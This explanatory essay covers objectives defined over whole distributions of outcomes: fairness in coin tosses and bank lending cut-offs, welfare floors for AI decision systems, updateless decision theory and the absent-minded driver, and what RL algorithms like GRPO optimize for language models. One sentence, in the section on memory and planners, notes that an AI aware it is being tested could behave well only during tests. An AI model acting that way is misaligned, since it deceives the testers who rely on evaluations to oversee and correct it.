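Under fairness of results, the mother has no reason to toss a coin, because one child will go without either way. This kind of fairness ranks the third scheme above the second even though each person faces the same gamble in both, so it violates Harsanyi's second condition. But it satisfies the independence axiom, because it averages scores for complete outcomes, each of which lists what everyone gets. Fairness of chances is consistent with people's indifference between the last two schemes but violates independence. Harsanyi's theorem rules out both kinds of fairness, for these different reasons. Only fairness of chances is a distribution-level objective in the strict sense.

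People may also want to equalize something other than chances or results. In an experiment on educational investment, *(Not) Playing Favorites* found that parents tried to equalize what they put into each child's education, but found no evidence that they disliked unequal outcomes.

### Two groups of 100 applicants

When a bank decides on many applications, its critics usually compare groups. *Equal selection rates* require the bank to approve the same share of each group. *Equal error rates* require it to make errors equally often across groups when comparing people who would behave the same way. The false negative rate is the share of good payers the bank refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves.

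Suppose the bank gains 2 when a borrower repays and loses 3 when one defaults. A loan to someone who repays with probability p is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, so the bank profits most by approving everyone whose chance of repaying is above 60 per cent.

| Chance of repaying | Average profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.5 | 30 | 10 |
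| 80 per cent | 1.0 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 per cent | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 per cent | −0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 per cent | −1.5 | 30 | 50 |

On average, 66 people in group A and 48 in group B would repay. The next table compares the most profitable rule with one with cut-offs of 75 per cent for group A and 45 per cent for group B.

| Measure | One cut-off, group A | One cut-off, group B | Two cut-offs, group A | Two cut-offs, group B |
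|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Good payers refused | 9 of 66 (14%) | 25 of 48 (52%) | 23 of 66 (35%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Defaulters approved | 13 of 34 (38%) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 17 of 52 (33%) |
| Profit | 75 | 25 | 65 | 15 |

No single decision can satisfy or violate either criterion. Suppose the bank has approved 50 people in group A and is considering a final applicant from group B. Approving this applicant makes the rates equal if the bank has already approved 49 others in group B, but unequal if it has approved 50, even though the applicant's file is the same in both cases. Likewise, refusing a good payer is a mistake about one person, but whether the error rates are equal depends on how often the bank makes that mistake in each group.

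The two-cut-off rule equalizes selection rates but not error rates, and such conflicts are common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, much of the early debate concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for US courts. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Computer scientists soon proved that if groups reoffend at different rates, a program can't equalize both kinds of error rate and make its scores equally predictive unless its predictions are perfect. *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a 2018 tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, warned that nearly all prominent definitions of fairness could cause serious harm when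 used as objectives.

In a 2025 proposal described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not care equally about both groups. Deborah Hellman had earlier argued that such a difference is only suggestive. The bank example illustrates her point. With a single cut-off, the bank applies the same gains and losses to everyone, yet it makes 13 false positives and 9 false negatives in group A, and 7 and 25 in group B. The ratios differ because fewer people in group B have high chances of repaying.

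### How a group target becomes two cut-offs

The two cut-offs come from putting a price on the gap between the groups. Since each group has 100 members, equal rates mean equal numbers of approvals. Suppose the bank maximizes

profit − λ · (approvals in A − approvals in B)

where λ is the price, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*. Approving someone in group A is now worth 5p − 3 − λ, and approving someone in group B is worth 5p − 3 + λ. Neither expression mentions any other applicant, so the bank can decide each case separately. It approves applicants if

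p > (3 + λ)/5 in group A, and p > (3 − λ)/5 in group B

With λ = 0.75, the cut-offs are 75 and 45 per cent, and the bank approves 50 people in each group. Equalising the rates reduces profit from 100 to 80. No other rule with equal rates gives a higher profit, because these cut-offs maximise the expression above, which equals profit when the gap is zero.

If the bank instead wants to refuse the same share of good payers in each group, the adjustment depends on the applicant's probability p of being a good payer. The value of an approval becomes 5p − 3 − μp/66 in group A and 5p − 3 + μp/48 in group B, where μ is the new multiplier. With μ = 48, the cut-off is about 70 per cent in group A and exactly 50 per cent in group B. Twenty people in group B are exactly at their cut-off, and the bank must approve each of them with a probability of about 83 per cent to equalize the rates. The bank therefore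 again needs a lottery between equal applicants, for much the same reason as the mother needs a coin toss.

The multiplier summarizes everything the bank needs to know about the other applicants, but only for the population used to calculate it. Suppose group B's finances improve, so that 20 of its applicants have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 50 have a 70 per cent chance and 30 have a 30 per cent chance. With a single cut-off of 60 per cent, the bank would now approve 70 people in each group and earn 130. If it keeps its old cut-offs, it approves 50 in group A and 70 in group B and earns 120. The old cut-offs, which were meant to remove a gap in approvals between the groups, now create one, even though the bank still judges every applicant's chance of repaying correctly. The rule can also change the population itself, for example by discouraging people in group A from applying.

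### Whether equal cases get equal treatment

With the original applicants, the two cut-offs lead the bank to refuse people in group A who have a 70 per cent chance of repaying while lending to people in group B who have a 50 per cent chance. Many people would call this unfair, since it treats the stronger applicant worse because of their group. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment seems to support them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can use it to defend rival criteria. The principle could require that people who would behave the same way get the same score, or that people with the same score be equally likely to repay.

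Brian Hedden defends only the second requirement, that a score should mean the same thing in each group. The bank meets this requirement under both rules because it changes its cut-offs but not the scores. The objection must therefore be about how the bank uses the scores.

Robert Long's reply is that mistakes can cost members of one group more than members of another, and that valuing those costs equally can require different cut-offs. Suppose good payers in group B have nowhere else to borrow, so that refusing one does 1.5 units more harm than refusing a good payer in group A. Counting this harm, the bank should approve people in group B if

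5p − 3 > −1.5p, or p > 46 per cent

With the original applicants, the cut-off would approve 70 people in group A and 50 in group B. Applying one cut-off to everyone is a strong reply to the charge of unequal treatment, but that argument supports scoring each case separately, without considering approval rates. The cut-off stays right if the population shifts, though the approval rates can remain unequal.

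Anyone who defends equal rates for their own sake has to explain why the bank should care about the pattern. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), raises a concern that does not depend on errors. If injustice has shaped who has the qualities that count as merit, a more accurate procedure will reproduce it more faithfully. David Gray Grant adds that disadvantaged people often lack the features that would identify them as good risks. A reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood may have no way to show that they differ from their neighbours, so two applicants with different scores may be more alike than they look.

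These arguments justify helping group B, but they don't show that the right amount of help is the amount that makes selection rates equal. Requiring equal rates would call for the same kind of help even if the groups differed for harmless reasons. The case for equal rates is strongest when the pattern itself is the harm, as when a whole neighbourhood loses access to credit.

### Taking turns

If the mother has a treat to give every week, a weekly coin toss gives both children equal chances, but over ten weeks there is about an 11 per cent chance that one of them gets eight or more. Taking turns gives each child exactly five, but the mother must remember who had the last one. If she can't, an independent fair toss each week is the best way to keep the totals close.

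One complaint jefftk reports from a losing child is "I had to go first last time!" This is a better argument than Benjamin's because it refers to something that happened. If the mother counts past treats as part of the current situation, she can decide each week by a simple rule, giving the treat to whichever child has had fewer.

A bank can use memory in a similar way, by keeping a running count of approvals and raising λ when group B falls behind or lowering it when group B gets ahead. After the change in group B's finances, this would gradually bring the two cut-offs back together. The drawback is that an applicant's result may then depend on the day of the decision. Someone in group B with a 50 per cent chance of repaying might get a loan when the group is behind but not when it is ahead.

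### A minimum for each person

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) apply multipliers to AI systems whose decisions affect many people with conflicting preferences. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A system's *impact* is the average change in features that its choices produce, compared with tossing a coin for every choice. Each person's welfare is linear in this impact, so the system can maximize total welfare one choice at a time.

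They then require that no person's welfare fall below a chosen floor. They prove that the best system under this constraint maximizes an ordinary weighted sum of people's welfare, with extra weight on those who would otherwise fall below their floors. Raising a floor never increases total welfare, and each further rise of the same size reduces it by at least as much as the one before.

Suppose a system makes two kinds of choice equally often on behalf of Ann and Ben. In the first kind, option X is worth 6 more than option Y to Ann and 2 less to Ben. In the second, X is worth 3 more to Ann and 2 less to Ben. Maximizing the total means always picking X, which leaves Ann an average of 2.25 better off per choice than under coin tosses and Ben 1 worse off. If the system must leave Ben no worse off than under coin tosses, it can count his gains and losses double. It then picks X in the first kind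 of choice and Y in the second. Ben's average gain over coin tosses is then 0 and Ann's is 0.75, so the total gain falls from 1.25 to 0.75.

Ben's floor protects only his average. He still loses whenever the first kind of choice comes up, so the floor doesn't guarantee a fair result in any particular case.

Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on four sets of real human choices:

| Subject | What people compared | Details |
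|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 5 features, about 400 comparisons per person |
| Food rescue | Two possible recipients of donated food | 7 features, 19 people with 45 comparisons each |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | 20 character types, 100 to 500 comparisons per person |
| Community Alignment | Two answers from a language model | 15 features, 2,387 people |

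The food-rescue features include a recipient's last donation and total donations, so a system that learns from these choices can consider past allocations while still deciding each case separately.

The researchers compare welfare floors with three other methods. The first maximizes total welfare. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a single model on everyone's pooled comparisons. The third, a *random dictatorship*, in effect picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would want. This gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, and nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

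On the language-model data, all three left some people worse off than coin tosses would have, so giving people equal chances of deciding did not guarantee everyone an acceptable result. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. Without one of these people in the data, everyone else would have done better.

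In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. None of the four data sets had this structure, and the method lost only part of the achievable welfare. People disagreed about which features were good or bad in the Moral Machine and language-model data, but mostly about how much the features mattered in the kidney and food-rescue data.

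These results depend on how the researchers measure welfare, because they infer the strength of a person's preferences from how consistently that person chooses. Someone who chooses erratically therefore counts for less in the total, even if the outcome matters a lot to them. The same mathematics can be used to set a floor for a group, based on its members' weighted preferences, but the experiments test floors only for individuals. A group floor would allow some members to do very badly as long as others did well enough to make up for it.

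As with the bank's cut-offs, the extra weights are right only for the people and choices used to calculate them. If Ann and Ben's system started to face the first kind of choice three times as often as the second, the doubled weight would leave Ben 0.5 below his floor, even though the system still followed the same rule in every choice.

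## Whether an agent that sees one situation can serve an objective that spans all of them

The bank can judge each applicant separately, and Ann and Ben's system can make its choices one at a time, because someone has already worked out the cut-offs and weights from all the cases together. An agent that sees only one situation and must work out such a rule itself needs to know how likely the other situations are, what it does in them, and which situation it is in.

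Suppose an agent answers A or B to each of three inputs and wants to maximize the entropy of its overall output. It knows that it answers A to input 1 and B to input 2. It has now received input 3, which arrives 30 per cent of the time. If input 1 arrives 50 per cent of the time and input 2 only 20 per cent, the agent should answer B, which makes the two outputs equally common and gives an entropy of 1 bit. If those two frequencies are swapped, it should answer A, because B would give only 0.72 bits. The agent cannot tell from input 3 which case it is in, so it needs past records or a designer who tells it the frequencies.

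### Two copies that must choose differently

Knowing what it does in other situations is harder for an agent, because that can depend on reasoning it has not finished. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, found a simple game that shows the difficulty. Omega, the powerful being from Fallenstein's bet, has copied an agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

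If copy 1 picks A with probability q₁ and copy 2 picks A with probability q₂, the chance that they differ is

q₁ + q₂ − 2q₁q₂

Because of the product q₁q₂, the best value for each choice depends on the other, as it did with x₁x₂ under mean minus variance. The game also resembles the two-input entropy example, where a fair coin on both inputs was optimal. In this game, however, both copies act in the same run, and fair coins win only half the time.

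Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. The agent doesn't update its beliefs on X. It asks what would happen throughout the world if S returned Y whenever it received X. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of an output as

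EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y on input X, according to a part of the agent that Wei Dai calls its "mathematical intuition". The agent returns the output with the highest value.

In the copying game, copy 1 must decide what its choice implies about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, and choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, then both options are worth $10 and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same program, reaches the same tie and also chooses A, so the copies get nothing.

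Wei Dai's fix, version 1.1, evaluates complete maps from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the best map f before considering its input X, then returns f(X). The copying game has four maps. The map that answers A to 1 and B to 2 pays $10, and so does the map that swaps those answers, while the other two pay nothing. The tie is now between two maps, and both copies break it in the same way, so they follow the same map and choose differently.

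The first version can also go wrong when copies need to agree. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and is asked to choose $10 or $20. The person making the offer also simulates what a copy of the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent expects its copy to choose $10, its best answer is $10. An agent using version 1.1 compares whole maps from coin results to answers, and so always chooses $20.

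A distribution-level objective can produce the same trap without any simulation. Suppose an agent that maximizes mean minus variance faces one of two equally likely situations, each offering a choice between payoffs of 10 and 13. As in the money example, it prefers to match the payoff it expects to take in the other situation. If it expects 10, it therefore takes 10 in both situations and scores 10, even though expecting 13 would have led it to take 13 in both and score 13.

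### Whether better beliefs would be enough

A defender of the first version can say that its rule is sound and only the mathematical intuition was bad. Suppose copy 1 is certain that A would lead to different choices and B to matching ones, while copy 2 is certain of the opposite. Copy 1 then picks A, copy 2 picks B, and both are right about what happens. A critic can reply that someone chose these beliefs to get the desired answer. The same method could make an agent choose any option, including the worst.

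A stronger defense states conditions on the agent's beliefs that don't mention the answer. The agent must be certain what each output leads to, and it must be right both about the output it gives and about what would have happened if only that output had been different. In the copying game, every set of beliefs that meets these conditions wins. But two sets meet them, one for each winning map, and both copies must have the same set. Whoever builds the agent has to pick one, which is the choice between maps that version 1.1 makes explicitly. It is also unclear why an agent should be certain what its copy will do before it has worked that out.

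Another suggestion is to use an obvious convention, such as matching 1 with A and 2 with B. This works for English speakers and for copies of one program, but the convention is itself a complete map that both players must share. If Omega labels the players with a spade and a club, two agents with different source code may order the labels differently. Version 1.1 doesn't solve that problem either, because it assumes that all the copies have the same code and preferences.

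### A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

An agent can have a good policy and still not know which situation it is in. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. An absent-minded driver is planning the trip home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. Passing both leads to a motel, for a payoff of 1. At an exit, the driver can't tell which one it is or remember having passed another.

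A driver who doesn't randomize must do the same thing at both exits, so the best plan is to keep going and sleep at the motel. Now suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit, using a separate random draw each time. The expected payoff is

4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The driver is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The payoff is 4 times the chance of getting home plus the chance of reaching the motel. This is linear in the outcome distribution but not in the policy, because the same p applies at both exits and so appears squared. The driver fails the first condition for splitting a problem into separate decisions, which is that the agent be free to choose separately in each situation.

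This is also why randomizing helps. If the driver tosses a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", the expected payoff is at most 1, the payoff of the better plan. The driver can continue once and then turn off only by randomizing separately at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein include a proof, first given by John Isbell in 1957, that such randomizing can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may pass through the same situation twice without knowing it.

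The trouble starts when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the second exit on two thirds of trips and the first on all of them, so the chance that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Call this chance α. If the driver now picks a new p for the rest of the trip, its expected value is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

With α = 3/5, this is highest at p = 1/3. The driver now wants to exit more often than planned, although nothing unexpected has happened and the payoffs are the same. A driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average 1 instead of 4/3. The only plan the driver would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

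Commenters on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) identified two mistakes in the review. First, the review treats α as fixed, although α depends on p. Correcting this gives a best p of about 0.53. That answer is still wrong because the calculation counts a trip that passes both exits twice, although the driver receives the payoff only once.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if the driver changes only the present choice and assumes that any other choice will follow the plan. Exiting now is then worth 2/5 · 4 = 8/5. A driver who passes the first exit can expect 2 from following the plan at the second, so continuing is worth 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1, which is also 8/5. The driver is indifferent and so has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, likewise conclude that planning and acting involve different considerations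 but don't conflict.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues that a well-formulated problem should never let one path pass through the same information set twice. One way to ensure this is to model two drivers with the same aim and let chance decide which driver is at which exit. That removes the paradox, but each driver must still anticipate what the other will do, as in the copying game.

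### What beliefs about location can and cannot do

The driver's calculation at the exit amounts to finding the slope of the plan's value. If c is the probability of continuing and e the probability of exiting, the value is c² + 4ce. Its derivative is 2c + 4e with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At the best plan, both equal 8/3, which is the earlier 8/5 multiplied by 5/3, the average number of exits the driver reaches.

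In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show that this holds in general. Choosing a policy when situations look alike means maximizing a polynomial. A causal reasoner who counts possible locations as the driver does will stop at any policy that no small change would improve, which may not be the best one. For instance, in the copying game, two copies that each toss a fair coin have no reason to change, because either choice wins half the time against a fair coin.

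Slopes also mislead about large changes, as Machina's local scores did. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) includes a simple example, and the driver is another. "Always continue" is worth 1, and extrapolating from the slope there gives a value of 3 for always exiting, which is actually worth 0.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 test problems and found that a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny ones. Methods that follow the slope of the objective handled much larger problems. The fastest were based on *regret matching*, which shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient methods and reached values at least as high, but none of these methods guarantees the best policy.

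Some beliefs about location lead to losses. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent enters a room once or twice, and it never remembers an earlier visit. An agent that gives each result of the toss a probability of one half will accept, on every visit, a bet that pays $1.10 if this is its only visit and costs $1 otherwise. It then wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, for an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a sort of money pump, though it doesn't meet Gustafsson's definition because the agent sometimes wins. An agent that gives each of the three possible visits equal weight puts the chance that this is its only visit at one third and refuses the bet.

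Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far suitable beliefs can lead a causal reasoner to choose the policy that is best ex ante. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might suspect that it is a simulation run by the predictor. If it is, its choice determines whether the $1 million goes into the closed box. An agent that gives this possibility a probability of one half therefore expects $499,500 more from taking only the closed box than from taking both.

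Less direct connections between agents' choices require stranger beliefs. Suppose Dorothea's twin Theodora faces a prisoner's dilemma twice, with no memory of the first time, and her choices resemble Dorothea's in a complicated way. Cooper and colleagues can represent one version of this resemblance by supposing that, each time, Theodora consults three simulations of Dorothea and usually follows the majority. Dorothea should then assign a 1-in-7 chance to being the real Dorothea, since she could also be any of the six simulations.

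They prove that, with beliefs like these, a causal reasoner can always accept the best advance policy, as long as other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy and they randomize independently each time they act. Worse policies may be acceptable too. If other parties' behaviour can change abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs work.

### Whether the independence axiom survives

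Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) goes further, arguing that the usual defence of the axiom doesn't apply when an agent doesn't know where it is within a single world. The defence is that only one possible world is real, so what would happen in another shouldn't affect preferences about this one. But when the agent is uncertain only about its location, the alternatives are all real, and what happens at one location can matter to what the agent should want at another.

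In his example, someone copies a person overnight, and both wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both want at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works, so they press C. The outcome "I receive vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other person receives. The agent could evaluate what happens to both people, but then the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

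A commenter proposed a game in which the player presses one of two buttons, forgets everything, and plays again. Button X pays $100 with probability p on every press. Button Y pays $150 with probability p on each press until it has paid once, and then pays nothing.

| Value of p | X both times | Y both times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $112.50 |
| 0.9 | $180 | $148.50 |

Y is always better for a single press, but for two presses it is better only if p is below 2/3. This doesn't violate the independence axiom, even though $150 is always better than $100 and both buttons seem to pay with the same probability. The axiom compares prizes that have the same probability, and the commenter explained that these don't. Averaged over both presses, Y pays with probability p(1 − p/2), because it may already have paid before the second press.

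Another commenter objected that a complete description of a world should say which person the agent is, which would leave nothing to be uncertain about. Wei Dai replied that the same world can contain both copies. In 2024 a reader raised a better objection to the vaccine case, which was that pressing C guarantees one of each and so is not a gamble between "both get A" and "both get B". Wei Dai agreed and said he had assumed causal decision theory, under which each person considers only the effects of their own press. He now thought the vaccine case counted more against that theory than against independence, though the argument might still work where the locations affect each other physically.

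The axiom still holds for complete outcomes in these games, but it is much less useful in practice because the agent can no longer find the best act for one location and ignore the rest. Vladimir Nesov suggested in the comments that the agent choose a whole strategy and treat its uncertainty about location as a constraint, so that it must act the same way in locations it can't tell apart. This approach is compatible with expected utility, unlike the preferences of Garrabrant's couple.

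### An agent inside its own distribution

All these examples assume that the agent can work out what each policy would lead to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why that is difficult for an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it reasons about. Someone playing a video game stands outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in mind. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete model of that world, which may also contain copies of the agent. The agent's own choice is also a fact about the world, one it may be able to predict before it chooses.

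Their *five-and-ten problem* shows how this can go wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice. Suppose it proves the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5. This makes the whole statement true, because the agent does not take the $10, and logic counts any "if" claim as true when its condition is false.

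The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, any statement with this property is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't prevent this, and a little uncertainty about its own hardware often doesn't either.

An agent with a distribution-level objective constantly relies on beliefs about its own choices, and these beliefs can cause trouble even without logical proofs. They can be wrong, as when the entropy agent answers B to both of its inputs and scores 0 because, on each input, it expects to answer A to the other. They can also be self-fulfilling, as when the mean-minus-variance agent takes 10 in both situations because it expects to.

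Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy in which the agent occasionally tries each act at random and learns from the results. This lets the agent learn what the $10 bill is worth. It doesn't help the mean-minus-variance agent if that agent experiments in one situation at a time. Switching to 13 in only one situation lowers its score, so experience seems to confirm the worse plan. To find the better plan, the agent has to try changing both choices together.

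Version 1.1 would compare the complete plans, but it depends on a mathematical intuition that nobody has fully specified. According to LessWrong, the agent needs probabilities for its own actions in every possible world, although the calculation is supposed to work out those actions. *Logical uncertainty* is the problem of assigning probabilities to facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. Demski and Garrabrant list it as open, along with the question of how to combine it with updatelessness.

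### Memory, coins and planners

The next table shows what each kind of help is worth to the driver, and to Wei Dai's two copies if Omega hides their numbers. In every row, the agent chooses the best available policy in advance.

| Help available | Driver's expected payoff | Each copy's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0 |
| One coin toss that both see | 1 | $0 |
| A separate random draw for each choice | 1.33 | $5 |
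| Random labels that always differ | 2 | $10 |
| Knowing which exit or which copy it is | 4 | $10 |

The labels help even though they carry no information about location. Suppose one exit, picked at random, has a red sign and the other a blue one. A driver who continues at red and exits at blue gets home half the time. A coin toss that both copies see can only make them act alike, so it doesn't help here, though it does when they should do the same unpredictable thing.

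Commitment in advance is the easiest remedy for a system that runs as many separate copies, because its designers can choose one rule before any copy starts. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute a similar reading of these problems to Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organization whose agents share its interests and follow its instructions. The rule can include separate random draws, if the copies can actually randomize at the required rate. This is often enough for a large population. If 100 copies each choose A or B with a fair coin, the share choosing A has a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. Separate draws are not enough when two particular copies must differ, since both may choose the same option.

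In that case they need distinct numbers or a way to communicate. Copies that can exchange messages could each draw a random ten-digit binary number, and the copy with the lower number would choose A. They would draw the same number less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If the copies already have distinct numbers, an operator can give them all the same random input. Each copy can use it to shuffle a list of tasks in the same way, then take the task whose position matches its own number. Every task then gets done once, and nobody without the random input can predict which copy will do which task.

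Memory is more powerful, but operators may have reasons to withhold it. In an example from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, a medical AI looks for blood donors, and people may refuse to disclose their HIV status unless it forgets everything about those it rejects. Safety testers also need to keep an AI system from knowing whether it is in a simulation, because it could otherwise behave well only during tests, as the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars did during emissions tests.

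A central planner can see all the situations and send each copy an instruction, but it then has to solve the whole problem itself and collect information that users may want to keep private. It doesn't always have to send detailed orders. For example, the planner for a bank that wants equal approval rates could send every branch the current value of λ, update it whenever the applicants change, and let each branch decide its own cases.

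## What reinforcement learning makes language models optimize

A language model usually answers one prompt without seeing the others, much as each branch of the bank decides its own cases. Its developers see many prompts during training, so they could use an objective that scores its answers jointly. Most current reinforcement learning instead adds up a separate score for each prompt, although that score is often a curved function of the model's chance of success.

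### From sampled answers to a pass rate

Much of this training uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The developer samples several answers to a prompt, marks each one right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), and adjusts the model's parameters to make right answers more likely. The model's *pass rate* p on a prompt is the probability that a sampled answer is right. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, then p is the sum of π(y) over all right answers.

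*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over prompts, where p is the probability of a correct answer to a prompt and h is an increasing function that differs between algorithms.

The plain policy gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, moves the parameters by R · ∇log π(y) for each sampled answer, where ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters. Since ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), the average update is

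E[R · ∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇p

with the sum taken over right answers. This algorithm therefore climbs p itself.

*Rejection sampling* discards the wrong answers and averages ∇log π(y) over the right ones. Among right answers, y has probability π(y)/p, where p is the model's total probability of giving a right answer, so the average update is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. The average update equals this gradient exactly if the developer keeps sampling until a fixed number of right answers has appeared.

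*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For a reward of 0 or 1 with mean p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales it:

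E[ (R − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇log π(y) ] = ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 · arcsin √p)

In the limit of large groups, GRPO therefore optimizes the arcsine of the square root of p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact identity for groups of any size. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it optimizes p itself.

Sometimes only the best of several attempts matters, as when a proof checker can pick out a valid proof. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · ∇p.

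The table shows how strongly each objective weights ∇p, the direction that raises a prompt's pass rate.

| Training method | Objective for one prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 · arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| Best of 8 attempts | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 7.46 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

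Rejection sampling and best-of-8 training give more weight to hard prompts. GRPO gives more weight to both very easy and very hard prompts, so removing the last few errors on an easy prompt counts as much as finding the first few successes on a hard one.

The weights are less extreme with small groups. For eight samples, Davis and Recht's formulas give GRPO weights of about 2.6, 1.9 and 2.6, and the weight for rejection sampling at p = 0.01 falls from 100 to 7.7. At that pass rate, all eight answers are wrong 92 per cent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the prompt.

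The choice of prompts also affects the objective. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) shows that discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong only rescales GRPO's average update. But if the developer favours prompts near a chosen pass rate, GRPO maximizes something close to the number of prompts with pass rates above it. The paper's method for choosing prompts raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.8 to 2.9 points over ordinary GRPO.

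### When the choice of curve matters

For a single prompt, every increasing function of p, the probability of a right answer, has the same optimum. Davis and Recht point out that the same is true across many prompts if the model is flexible enough to put all its probability on right answers to every prompt. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself, although the choice may affect how training proceeds.

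Log p and the arcsine are not linear in the probabilities, but they are applied to each prompt separately. A model that can freely adjust its answers to each prompt can therefore optimize one prompt at a time, just as an agent can optimize one situation at a time when it penalizes only the variance within each situation.

The curves lead to different results when prompts compete for the same parameters. As an extreme case, suppose a model can't tell two kinds of question apart. The right answer is A for the first kind, which makes up 80 per cent of the questions, and B for the second. If the model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its pass rates on the two kinds are q and 1 − q.

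| Objective | Best probability of answering A |
|---|---|
| p | 1 |
| 2 · arcsin √p | 1 |
| log p | 0.8 |
| 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | about 0.55 |

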